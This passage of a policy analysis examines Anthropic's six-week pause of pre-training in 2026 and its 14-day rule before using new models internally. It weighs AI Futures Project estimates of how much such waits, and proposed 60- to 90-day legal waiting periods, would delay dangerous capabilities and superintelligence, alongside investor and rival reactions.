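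The argument is weaker if distillation is already becoming harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, withholding a model deprives a Chinese rival of much less than it used to. But a ChinaTalk article points out that developers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, even when its reasoning is hidden.

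Amodei did not say how large Anthropic's lead was in February or how much of it remained in June, so his claim is hard to test. Comparing the models on sale in those months would measure the commercial lead, but rivals may have had better unreleased models. They may also have worked harder because they knew about Mythos, or less hard because they couldn't try it.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

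In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run instead of a release, moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

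Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but in the simulation run by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later.

The project simulates how AI gradually takes over AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next. The figure is so small when other research continues during the delay because the company loses only the extra research the next model would have added. As a simplified example, suppose the current model lets the company do 90 per cent as much research per day as the next one would. If the next model arrives six weeks late, the company loses 10 per cent of six weeks, or about four days. It can recover some of that time, because a run that starts in January can use what the researchers have learned since November.

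In general, a delay of *D* days costs about

*D* × (1 − old pace/new pace),

before any catching up. So the result depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If the current model allowed only half as much research per day, the loss would be three weeks. This is a real uncertainty now that OpenAI has reported much faster progress in pre-training.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 14-day rule, which exempts safety and security work, could matter more than the six-week delay. In the example, each two-week wait before using a new model delays the company by only 1.4 days, but applying the rule to 20 successive improvements would delay it by four weeks.

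Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human abilities.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
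| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

These figures assume that companies keep waiting as progress accelerates. Anthropic has not promised to do so, and calls its rule an experiment. Lifland's figure for the longer wait also assumes that companies apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. Because both sets of estimates come from the same model, their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

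They also depend on a forecast of very fast progress. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If so, even four weeks is a noticeable share of the time left before then.

If a company follows a waiting rule before using a new model in its own research but releases the model as soon as it is ready, rivals can use it for their research first. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in releasing models before companies use them internally, because the public gets more time to respond. But a rival could gain up to two weeks' use of a better research assistant under Anthropic's rule, or up to three months under a 90-day rule that covered only the developer's own models. Anthropic avoids most of this for now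 because it has paused the general release of new frontier models.

### The lead and the calendar

Amodei compares the six-week delay with the gap between companies, while Lifland asks how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive.

Suppose Anthropic would reach such a capability in month 12 and its closest rival in month 15. If the delay set Anthropic back the full six weeks, it would lose half its lead, and the capability would first appear six weeks later. If the rival were due in month 13 instead, Anthropic would lose its whole lead, and the capability would appear only one month later. A company can therefore lose first place while giving everyone else very little extra time.

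But the choice of measure explains only part of the difference. If Anthropic reaches dangerous capabilities two or three days later than planned, its lead in reaching them shrinks by only that much. It loses up to six weeks in the narrower sense that its next base model, and the products that depend on it, will arrive later than planned. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that smaller experiments continue and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. So he and Lifland probably also disagree about how much of that time Anthropic can make up.

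Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than the delay itself. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following. With the crowding exponent of 0.6, progress would slow by about 8 per cent if Anthropic had 1,000 people working on capabilities and moved 130 of them. Over a year, Anthropic would lose about a month of progress, although some safety work also makes models more capable.

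Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining the indexes they track. The delay was also partly public already. Anthropic's October prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month, so people who bought shares in November could have known about it.

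Rivals could have read the prospectus too, but we don't know whether it changed their plans. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had also paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It later released the model even though outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Each company had its own security reasons for pausing, so the pauses aren't clear evidence that the companies were matching each other's caution.

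Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, so the public has only the company's word for the length of the delay. The author believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check such dates in future by recording a company's training plans before it changes them, but they still could not observe what OpenAI and Google would have done if Anthropic had started in November.
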